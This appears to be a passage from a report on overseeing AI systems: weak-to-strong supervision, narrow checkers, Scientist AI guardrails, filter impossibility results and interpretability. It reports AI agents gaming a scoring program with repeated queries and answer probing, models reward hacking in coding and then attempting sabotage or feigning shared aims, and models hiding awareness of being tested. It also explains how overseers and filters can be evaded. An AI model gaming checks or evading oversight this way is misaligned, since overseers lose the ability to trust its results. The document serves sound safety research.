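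The MMLU result is weaker support for equal checkers than it first appears, because models of the same size can differ in ability. In the most successful pair, the checker could answer 72% of the questions correctly on its own, while the model it checked could answer 56%. The only same-sized pair with equal accuracy scored 0.58, not far above guessing. The researchers didn't test any checker that was less accurate than the model it checked.

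In seven comparisons in their detailed results, a larger model from the same family and a similarly large model from another family both checked a small model's answers. Surprisingly, the relative did at least as well every time, though some of the differences were tiny. On MMLU, for example, Qwen-7B scored 0.84 when checking its small relative, and Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 on the same answers. When the checker has much more knowledge than the model it checks, a shared family apparently does little harm. This doesn't help someone checking a frontier model, which has no far larger relative available.

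Other measurements disagree about how much family matters. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different companies. A company's name is also an unreliable guide to a model's origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

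Developers often make a specialist by training an existing model further on examples of judging. If they start from the same base model as the checked system, the specialist begins with the same factual gaps. Examples of good verdicts may make it stricter or more consistent, but they won't supply a fact that both models lack, such as a particular drug interaction. A broad model that another company trained on different data might have learned that fact, and so could share fewer of the system's errors than the specialist does. However, none of these studies tested a specialist built from the checked model's own base.

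The developer can compare candidate overseers by counting how many of the checked system's known errors each one catches and how many of the system's correct outputs each one rejects.

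## What a weaker supervisor can teach a stronger model

An overseer that catches no errors can still be useful if developers train the system on its verdicts. Suppose a small model labels 10,000 customer reviews as positive or negative and gets a fifth of them wrong. A developer then trains a much larger model on those labels. The larger model may misjudge far fewer than a fifth of new reviews. In this method, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, the smaller model is the supervisor and the larger one is the student.

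Unlike a checker, a supervisor finishes its work when training ends, and nobody catches the errors the student still makes. A supervisor therefore has no catch rate and should be judged by how good the student becomes.

### Measuring the student's progress

The usual measure is *performance gap recovered*. It compares the student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, which is the score the same student reaches if developers train it on the right answers:

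performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 12 points of the 30-point gap, or 0.4 of it. This fraction is 0 for a student that only matches its supervisor and 1 for a student that reaches the ceiling, though in this example that student still gets 10% of the questions wrong.

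The measure can give a supervisor credit for what the student already knew. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to supervise one with 14 billion on multiple-choice questions. The supervisor scored 52.6%, and the ceiling was 87.0%. The student scored 79.4% before any training on the task, which already covered 0.78 of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling. The researchers therefore measured progress from the student's initial score instead.

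### The first experiments

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might train models that were better than them at a task. No such general models existed yet, so the researchers put a small model in the human's place. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. To find the larger model's ceiling, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest.

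| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About half, when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training models of intermediate size along the way |
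| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences |

The last task, predicting human preferences, had the worst results. It is also the closest to oversight, because developers use models that make these predictions to train chatbots.

Suppose the student gives a 95% probability that a review is positive, but the supervisor labels it negative. Ordinary training pushes the student towards "negative", and the reward for confidence pushes it back towards "positive". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this reward raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made smaller students slightly worse. It presumably also strengthens any mistakes the student is already confident about, so it suits students that are already good at the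 task.

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the language experiments and found that students beat their supervisors on all but four of the datasets. But Burns and colleagues give two reasons to think their results are optimistic. Their students had been trained on a great deal of human writing about similar tasks, while a future model may have to apply abilities that no person has demonstrated. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people say, so they could easily learn to predict their human supervisors' mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had not been trained to imitate GPT-2.

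### AI researchers take over the problem

The best results so far come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. It used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The student had to learn to judge which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, and whether a piece of code is right, so a success would produce a better checker.

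Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, sharing findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 0.97, and their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

Many of their methods estimate which of the supervisor's labels are reliable. One of the simpler ones, which recovered 0.68, first trains the student on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then trains it more gently on all of them. Another recovered 0.78 by combining each label with the untrained student's preference. If the supervisor prefers reply A but is often wrong on such pairs, and the student clearly prefers B, the method shifts the label towards B.

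The researchers then tried two of the methods on the other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved there. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, where the untrained student's judgement was much poorer.

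A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system gave an improvement of half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Wen and colleagues identify the method in this trial as the one that had recovered 0.78, though Anthropic describes it as the most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show how the 0.97 method would do. The method it tested needs the untrained model to have clear preferences, and on the production data they were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely.

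The AI researchers also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They trained many students from different random starting points, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation.
- They recovered hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose or fell.
- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor.
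- In coding, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be wrong. They also ran the code against tests to see whether it worked.

None of the human researchers had predicted these tricks. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but each time they patched the set-up, the agents found a new trick. The scoring program compared predictions with the right answers, which is about as sound as a narrow checker can be, but the agents could still exploit it because they could send it as many requests as they liked. Limiting requests helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

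Unlimited scoring probably inflated the 0.97 as well, because the agents chose their methods by looking at results on the test questions. The figures for mathematics and coding are a better guide, although the researchers adjusted the methods' settings for those tasks. Running the code is cheating only because the experiment was about learning from a weak supervisor. Any sensible overseer would run it, since running tests is a much better way to judge code than relying on a model with half a billion parameters.

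### Which errors the student inherits

A student model can outperform the supervisor it learns to copy. In the simplest theory, this happens because the student learns only those of the supervisor's errors that it can represent.

Suppose the price of a house depends only on its floor area. A supervisor accounts for area correctly, but it adds £1,000 if the house is new and subtracts £1,000 if it is old. It also adds £2,000 if the house has an even number and subtracts £2,000 if the number is odd. If half the houses are new, half have even numbers, and the two have nothing to do with each other, then the supervisor's average squared error, in thousands of pounds, is

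1² + 2² = 5

A student learns from the supervisor's prices by fitting a formula to them. If the formula can use only floor area and age, the student learns the mistake about age. The formula can't represent the mistake about house numbers, so with enough examples the extra £2,000 on even-numbered houses cancels the missing £2,000 on odd-numbered ones, and the student's squared error is 1. A student that can use area and house number, but not age, learns the other mistake and has a squared error of 4. A student that can use all three learns both mistakes and has a squared error of 5, the same as its supervisor.

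All three students can represent the truth, because they all know the floor area. More generally,

student's squared error = part of the truth it can't represent + part of the supervisor's error it can represent

where each part is the average of a square. A student with a large first term can do worse than its supervisor.

A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine its value as a teacher. Suppose a second supervisor's only mistake is to add or subtract £1,500 for age. Its squared error is 2.25, less than half of the first supervisor's 5. But the student that can use area and age has a squared error of 2.25 when trained by the second supervisor and 1 when trained by the first. The first supervisor is the better teacher for that student, even though it is less accurate, while the second is better for a student that can use area and house number.

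Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for any number of supervisors. In their example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove that a developer can't always find the best teacher by comparing the supervisors' labels, because two situations that look identical to a developer without the right answers can require opposite choices. A method like Weaver's, which estimates accuracy from agreement, can't avoid this problem. The developer needs some right answers, and the number needed depends mainly on how many supervisors are being compared, not on the student's size.

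The theorems cover students that fit a fixed set of features linearly, such as the house-price formulas. A large language model can represent almost any mistake, so with unlimited training on the labels it would presumably copy all of its supervisor's mistakes. In practice it probably doesn't, because some mistakes are much harder to learn than others. A student can easily learn to label every sarcastic review as positive if its supervisor does so, but it has no pattern to learn when the supervisor mislabels reviews more or less at random.

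The experiments fit this account fairly well. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues saw its accuracy at predicting preferences rise early in training and then fall, before it had seen every example once. By then it was learning the supervisor's errors. Larger students also copied fewer of those errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. A large student often knows how to do the task already, and the labels only have to indicate which task it is. On many of the language tasks, showing the largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them.

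Shared errors matter here too, because training reinforces any mistakes the supervisor and student already have in common. Li and Cai cite Goel and colleagues' finding that a student's gain depends on both accuracy and how well the student and its supervisor complement each other.

### Leaving out the doubtful labels

A developer can also discard the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to identify them from the supervisor's internal activity at the moment it finishes an answer. Training the network requires some questions with known answers, but these can come from a different test of the same kind. The student then learns only from the labels the network rates highest.

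The table compares this with training on the same number of unfiltered labels and with training on the same number of correct answers. All the models are from the Qwen3 family, and the figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Task | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (0.6 billion parameters supervising 14 billion) | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
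| Competition mathematics (1.7 billion supervising 8 billion) | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles (0.6 billion supervising 14 billion) | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

In chess, the student did better with filtered labels than with correct answers. This can happen because the filter also determines which puzzles the student trains on, and it tends to keep easier ones. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Filtering recovered much less in chess with models from another family, OLMo 2, where the largest student scored 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct answers.

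The filter is a narrow checker. It checks one thing about one supervisor's labels, and it works less well when moved to a different kind of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. This narrowness does little harm in teaching, as long as what the student learns from the examples the teacher can judge also applies to the others. If a teacher can judge only a fifth of the available examples, the developer can train on that fifth and discard the rest. An overseer that checks outputs in use has to deal with every one, so low coverage is a much greater handicap there.

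### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Where a weaker supervisor is uncertain, its labels give the stronger model hardly any guidance, and the model may become very confident in a wrong answer. An average score can hide this problem because the model may do very well everywhere else.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured how often the student was confidently wrong where its supervisor was uncertain. A Llama model with three billion parameters supervised one with eight billion on pairs of replies in which people had marked the better reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the student counted as confidently wrong if it scored the better reply below 0.25, and the supervisor counted as uncertain if it scored that reply between 0.25 and 0.75. Across four combinations of training methods, each tried on two datasets, these cases made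 up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's errors.

The highest figure came from training both supervisor and student with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's outputs. But the same combination gave only 7.3% on the other dataset, so the training method alone probably doesn't explain the result. Failures were more common where the student's confidence varied more across repeats of the supervisor's labelling. The rank correlation was 0.93, but there were only eight cases.

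There are better reasons to doubt the numbers. The students got between 47% and 56% of the pairs wrong, about what they would get by guessing, so they had hardly learned the task. The spread of the worst student's confidence scores in one table is also too small to allow the number of confident errors reported in another, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The researchers call the failure "blind-spot deception", but they measured only confidence, and a student can be confidently wrong without deceiving anyone.

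The failure is still plausible, and a supervisor with a narrow subject would be especially vulnerable to it. Suppose a supervisor competent only in tax law has to label answers on both tax and medicine. Its medical labels will be close to random, and the student's medical answers will depend almost entirely on what it had learned before. The developer could leave medicine out of the training, as the filter would, but that would also leave the student's medical errors uncorrected.

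### Comments instead of verdicts

A weak model may be able to help a stronger one without deciding whether its answer is right. For example, a reader who can't solve an equation might still notice that the solution never considers negative numbers. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it.

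| Test | Strong model alone | After the weak model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| 60 competition mathematics problems | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| PhD-level science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |

The weak model could solve only 40% of the mathematics problems by itself, and the gain in mathematics is two more problems out of 60. Only the gain in following instructions is large.

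Part of that gain may come from the act of revising rather than from the comments. Jin and colleagues didn't test a strong model that revised its answer without any comments. They did test bad comments, where possible using ones that had led the strong model to change a right answer to a wrong one. Given 16 attempts at each instruction, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of instructions on its own, 88.0% with bad comments and 90.8% with ordinary ones. But on the science questions, bad comments removed the benefit. Within 16 attempts, the strong model found a right answer to 83.8% of the questions on its own, 83.3% with bad comments and 90.4% with ordinary ones.

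The researchers then trained the strong model to answer without comments as it would have answered with them. Its score for following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training but fell to 39.3% by the tenth. A developer would need the correct answers to know to stop after the sixth round.

The training also relied on known answers to filter the weak model's comments. The researchers kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. This may be a good way to use a weak critic, but it doesn't show that a weak critic is enough where nobody knows the answers.

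### Supervisors that know one subject

The supervisors in these language-model experiments are mostly small general models, less capable than their students but not narrower in subject. Burns and colleagues did train each supervisor for a single task, but it had already learned from the same broad range of text as the student. The experiments therefore support narrow oversight only indirectly, by showing that a supervisor can be less capable at a task than the system it trains to do it.

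One smaller experiment by Burns and colleagues comes closer to testing a supervisor that knows only one domain. They used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that can only sort pictures into categories, to label pictures for a student built on DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student became significantly better than AlexNet at sorting pictures. But it was trained only on the task AlexNet can do, so the result doesn't show whether what it learned carries over to subjects the supervisor knows nothing about.

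Proof checkers are an even clearer case of a narrow teacher. Google DeepMind trained its AI prover, AlphaProof, on verdicts from the proof checker Lean. But those verdicts are almost never wrong, so AlphaProof didn't have to overcome its supervisor's mistakes, which is the difficult part of weak-to-strong supervision.

One argument for relying on such narrow, reliable teachers comes from the safety researcher Ansh. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* distinguishes between making the overseer stronger and getting the student to learn the right lesson from a weak one, and recommends combining the two. Ansh would rather supervise an AI system well on hard problems in a subject that people can check, and hope that the lesson carries over to a similar subject that they can't. People more often imagine supervising the system weakly in the subject they care about and hoping that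 it will do better than its supervisors.

Ansh's example is designing secure cryptographic protocols, which may be as hard as AI safety research. People are better at judging the protocols than the safety research, perhaps only because they have spent more effort on cryptography so far. A supervisor in this plan would be narrow but strong in its subject, whereas the supervisors in most of the experiments were broad and weak.

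There is little evidence that the lesson would carry over to other subjects. The best method in Anthropic's study, which agents had developed on chat, also worked on mathematics, but the student still learned mathematics from labels on mathematics problems. To test Ansh's idea, researchers would have to train a student on one subject and then examine it on another in which it had received no supervision.

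Even a good result in such a test might not be conclusive, because researchers can run the test only in subjects where they have the answers, and a deceptive student could probably recognise those subjects. Ansh points out that such a student could behave well in cryptography, where people can check its work, and badly in safety research, where they can't.

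## The argument that an overseer must match the system it checks

A system that behaves well only where people can check its work will get past any overseer whose scope is smaller than the system's range. Some researchers conclude that an overseer has to be at least as broad and capable as the system it checks. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The checked system can make serious errors anywhere in its range.
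2. An overseer can't recognise an error in work that it doesn't understand.
3. When developers train or select a system against a fixed checker, the system drifts towards errors that the checker misses.

The premise about range implies that the overseer must cover every subject the system covers, and the premise about understanding implies that it must be as good as the system at each one. The premise about drift implies that an overseer with a high catch rate may not maintain that rate.

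### Many causes, few dangerous actions

The premise about range is clearly true of a general language model, which can get a drug dose wrong as easily as a filing deadline. But it requires only that the overseer as a whole cover that range, and several narrow checkers could do that together.

An overseer may also need fewer capabilities than the system it checks, because different errors can lead to the same harmful action. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills is about to send £80,000 to a fraudster. It may have misread an invoice, acted on a forged email or misunderstood a contract. A rule checker that can't interpret invoices, emails or contracts can still stop the payment, whichever mistake caused it, because the account isn't on the list of approved suppliers.

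This works only if the harm requires an action that a program can recognise. The same checker would let through an inflated bill from an approved supplier. If the agent advises a director to sign a ruinous contract, the harm comes from the advice itself, so the overseer has to understand contracts to catch it.

### Ashby's law and a checker that only blocks

People sometimes defend the need for a matching overseer with the *law of requisite variety*, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different states something can be in. Ashby's slogan was that only variety can destroy variety. In its simplest form, the law is

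number of possible results ≥ number of possible disturbances ÷ number of possible responses

It holds whenever different disturbances, met with the same response, lead to different results.

Suppose a clock may be fast by any whole number of hours from 0 to 11, and its owner can turn it back by 0, 4 or 8 hours. There are 12 disturbances and three responses, so even the best choices leave at least four possible results. If the clock is ten hours fast, for example, turning it back by eight leaves it two hours fast. To correct the clock every time, the owner needs 12 responses, one for each disturbance.

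If the owner can only cover the clock or leave it alone, those two responses are enough to prevent anyone from reading a wrong time, because a covered clock looks the same however wrong it is. The law's condition fails, so the law doesn't require 12 responses. For the same reason, a checker that only blocks outputs doesn't need as many possible responses as the system has possible errors, so its output can be much narrower than the system's.

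An owner who covers a clock when it is wrong still has to know when it is wrong. Ashby's law concerns the number of responses available and doesn't specify how much knowledge it takes to choose between them. That question belongs to the premise about understanding. Blocking a wrong answer also leaves users without any answer, just as nobody can tell the time from a covered clock. If users need a right answer, something has to supply the correction.

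### Overseers that know what the system knows

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, developed the premise about understanding in blog posts from the mid-2010s. He was mainly thinking of overseers that score a system's outputs during training. If the system can produce something harmful that the overseer would score highly, training may teach the system to produce it. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to be more capable than the system being trained.

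He also saw that greater ability might not be enough, and called the remaining difficulty *informed oversight*. Suppose a model is asked for an original story and copies one from an obscure magazine. An editor who writes much better than the model may still accept the story, because the editor has never seen the magazine and so lacks information the model used.

Christiano proposed assembling a capable enough overseer from weaker parts. A person trains the next version of an AI system with help from many copies of the current one. That person couldn't check a 500-page building plan alone, but could ask one copy whether the beams can carry the roof, another whether the exits meet the fire code, and so on. Together, the person and the copies may be more capable than the new version, even if none of them is alone. This works only if people can split a hard question into easier ones without losing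 anything important, which may not be possible for a question such as whether the building is worth its price.

This view allows for narrow checkers, provided that together they understand enough. People who accept the premise about understanding want AI to help with oversight because, if an overseer must match the system, a person working alone can't oversee a system that is better than people at the job.

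### Rejecting an answer without knowing what is wrong

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested two abilities that the premise about understanding treats as one: deciding whether a solution is flawed and, if it is, identifying the error. Models read long solutions, some sound and some flawed, to difficult problems. For some subjects they checked the solutions sentence by sentence. Experts had already marked the errors, and another language model judged whether each description of an error matched the experts'.

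The table shows how often the best model and a human baseline identified the right error. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would presumably do better.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on code for wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |
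| US law | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 87% |

The medical baseline comes from one clinician, and Recchia and colleagues note that several clinicians working together might have done better. But a hospital that relied on one doctor to check answers like these would have an overseer worse at finding errors than the models were. If the argument for matching is right, it applies to that doctor as much as to a small program.

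Errors were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion, and both models and people missed most of them. Reviewers of these arguments had no false conclusion to prompt them to look for a mistake.

On PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but worse at identifying the error. A checker can therefore reject bad work without understanding what is wrong with it, so the premise about understanding is false if taken literally. This ability might be enough for a checker that only blocks outputs. But the checker may be relying on a clue that tends to accompany errors, such as a clumsy sentence. Recchia and colleagues worry that such clues may stop working on harder problems. More capable systems also make errors that are harder to detect, as Zhou and colleagues found, so the clue may vanish when the developer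 upgrades the checked system.

Knowledge did seem to help. On the same science questions, the best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. The model o3 found it in 79% when it could also see a correct solution. This suggests that the models missed some errors because they lacked information. It also means that an overseer can get some of the knowledge it needs from a reference solution, which is easier than matching the system, though a new problem may not have one.

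### How success falls as the gap grows

If an overseer doesn't have to match the system exactly, one would like to know how far behind it can be. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale,

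weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

so a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points.

The gap in this formula is the difference in skill at the particular game. Engels and colleagues estimated that this skill stays flat while a model's general ability is too low for it to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. They fitted this pattern to four games, then estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one. When the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate was 52% in a debate, 14% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10% at finding a backdoor in code and 9% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

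These figures are discouraging for anyone hoping to oversee a far more capable system, but they don't show that an overseer must match it. With the same gap in general ability, success rates differed fivefold depending on the task. Once a model has mastered a game, its opponent gains no further advantage from being more intelligent in general. Checking a formal proof is an extreme case, because the checker does its job perfectly however clever the prover is. The experiments also tested only general language models. A specialist might be much better at one kind of oversight than its general ability would predict.

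### An equal that has no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept that an overseer should match the system it checks and try to make such an overseer safe. Their proposed Scientist AI would have as much knowledge of the world as possible but no goals. Its *world model* produces theories that could explain what people have observed and gives each theory a weight. Its *inference machine* uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question.

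As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Take the clinic whose agent wants to delete records from an old server. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world model has three theories about who still uses the server:

- Nobody uses it. This theory has a weight of 70%, and the deletion would do no harm.
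- A few staff use it occasionally. This has a weight of 20%, with a 1% chance of harm.
- The pharmacy's software depends on it. This has a weight of 10%, with a 50% chance of harm.

The probability of harm is then

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.052

or about 5%. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A checker that settled on the likeliest theory would have seen no risk at all. But the calculation only helps if one of the theories mentions the pharmacy, and thinking of that theory takes broad knowledge of how clinics work.

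Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards", because an agent might otherwise circumvent it easily. They also propose extra defences for when the guardrail is running, so they don't treat equal ability as sufficient.

To explain why Scientist AI would be safe despite being so capable, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, and argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Scientist AI is intelligent, but it has no goals and can only return probabilities. It is passive and narrower than an agent in output, but it isn't narrower in subject or less capable. Bengio and colleagues see narrow knowledge as a way to make agents less dangerous, so in their view it suits the system being checked better than its overseer.

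Scientist AI's designers acknowledge that it has weak points. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. The designers also plan to adapt an existing frontier model in the short term, and train a new kind of system from scratch only later. An adapted model would start with any mistakes it shares with the systems it guards.

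Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from donors, to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic November 2026 magazine article, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. The idea that knowledge and goals can be separated in a system this capable therefore remains mostly untested.

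### A limit on outside filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, come closest to proving that an overseer can fail because it is weak. They study *filters*, programs that accept or reject a model's prompts or outputs without access to its internal workings. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, they prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Unlike Rice's theorem, which applies to every checker that is a program, this result depends on the difference in computing time between filter and model.

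The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that the models people use are among them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned into real attacks before. In 2016, for example, someone stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network that had once seemed purely theoretical.

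The theorem also concerns computing time rather than breadth, so it rules out a fast filter that knows about every subject but leaves open a slow one that knows about only one. It applies to filters that must accept most harmless prompts, so it doesn't affect a gate that allows only fifty approved requests. For outputs, Ball and colleagues point out that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. This is the case for the rule checker that compares a payment with a list of suppliers.

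Another of their theorems, which is awkward for both sides, shows that in some situations no efficient filter can tell a model's harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model did. In these situations, neither the filter nor the model can consult whatever determines how harmful an output is. Even more computing power than the system has is not enough, so the theorem doesn't support replacing a narrow filter with an equally powerful one.

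### Why keep the untrusted system?

Ball and colleagues argue from their results that Scientist AI faces a dilemma. If the guardrail is less capable than the system it guards, it may miss harmful requests. If it is equally capable and people trust it, they could have it do the work instead of the untrusted system. Ball and colleagues expect the two to cost about the same to run, so they see little reason to keep both.

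One reply is that judging a job can cost much less than doing it, even for an overseer that costs more to run. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps to complete a task at a cost of £1 each, and the trusted system costs £10 a step. Using the trusted system for everything would cost £10,000. If a rule checker can pick out the 20 steps that nobody could undo, and the trusted system reviews only those, the total is

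1,000 × £1 + 20 × £10 = £1,200

Checking only the 20 steps saves less if the trusted system has to read the other 980 to understand them. It could also miss harm that builds up through steps that each look reversible.

A second reply is that Scientist AI would have the agent's knowledge and could judge as well as the agent, but couldn't do the agent's job. Scientist AI answers questions, while the agent does things like book flights and write software. People could make Scientist AI do those things too, but they would have to give it goals and the power to act, which the design leaves out to make it trustworthy.

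Ball and colleagues object that some harm can't be judged without acting. For example, perhaps nobody can find out that the pharmacy's software needs the old server until somebody switches the server off. This limits what a system that only answers questions can judge, but an overseer doesn't need goals to overcome the limit. A technician or a simple script could switch off a copy of the server in a test environment and report what broke.

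The dilemma also assumes that people trust the overseer completely. Banks often require two employees to approve a large transfer, although either could do it alone, because the bank doesn't fully trust either one. Similarly, two equally capable AI systems can check each other when people don't fully trust either system. This helps less if the two often make the same mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies often do.

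### Access to the model's internals

The filters in these theorems have no access to the model's internals, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety will require such access. It could also let a weaker overseer succeed. If the checked system's internals already indicate that something is wrong, the overseer may only have to detect that signal. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to find doubtful labels in this way, and it did not have to solve the problems itself.

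Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to aim mainly to explain fully how they work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may soon catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A retrieval checker or AI judge that depends on written reasoning can check less when a model writes down less of it.

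One of the team's tools translates internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers record the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a network computes while it processes text.
2. One language model writes a description of these numbers.
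3. Another language model tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone.
4. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original.

A description that leaves out something important makes the numbers harder to reconstruct, so training favours informative descriptions, though it doesn't directly reward true ones. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they used other methods to confirm what the descriptions had revealed.

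Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but hadn't said so. An overseer that saw only the outputs might have missed this, however capable it was, because a model that suspects a test can write the same answer as one that doesn't. This is another instance of Christiano's informed oversight problem, and here the missing information came from access to the model's internals.

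This doesn't show that the overseer can be narrow. Both language models in the tool start as copies of the model they examine, so they are as broad as it is. A small network trained to look for one known pattern would be much narrower, but it could find only that pattern. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider methods that inspect activations reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Learning what the checker misses

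Training a system against a narrow checker's verdicts lowers the share of the system's errors that the checker catches, even if the training only removes errors within the checker's scope. The premise about drift adds that training can also produce more of the errors that the checker misses. Suppose that 60 of a system's 100 outputs are good, 30 contain errors that the checker detects, and 10 contain errors outside its scope. If the checker blocks the 30 it detects, 10 of the 70 outputs that reach users are bad, or about 14%.

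Training tends to favour bad outputs that pass the check if they are easier to produce than good ones. Suppose the system learns to replace the 30 rejected outputs with 10 good ones and 20 bad ones that pass. The checker's records now contain no rejections, but 30% of what users receive is bad, about twice the earlier share.

Developers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score on a task without doing what the task was for. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to exploit the scoring of real coding tasks during training. The models then misbehaved more widely, with some attempting sabotage and some pretending to share their developers' aims. So errors that a program-based check misses in coding may lead to misbehavior elsewhere, which makes a narrow checker's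 blind spots more serious than its coverage alone would suggest.

Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

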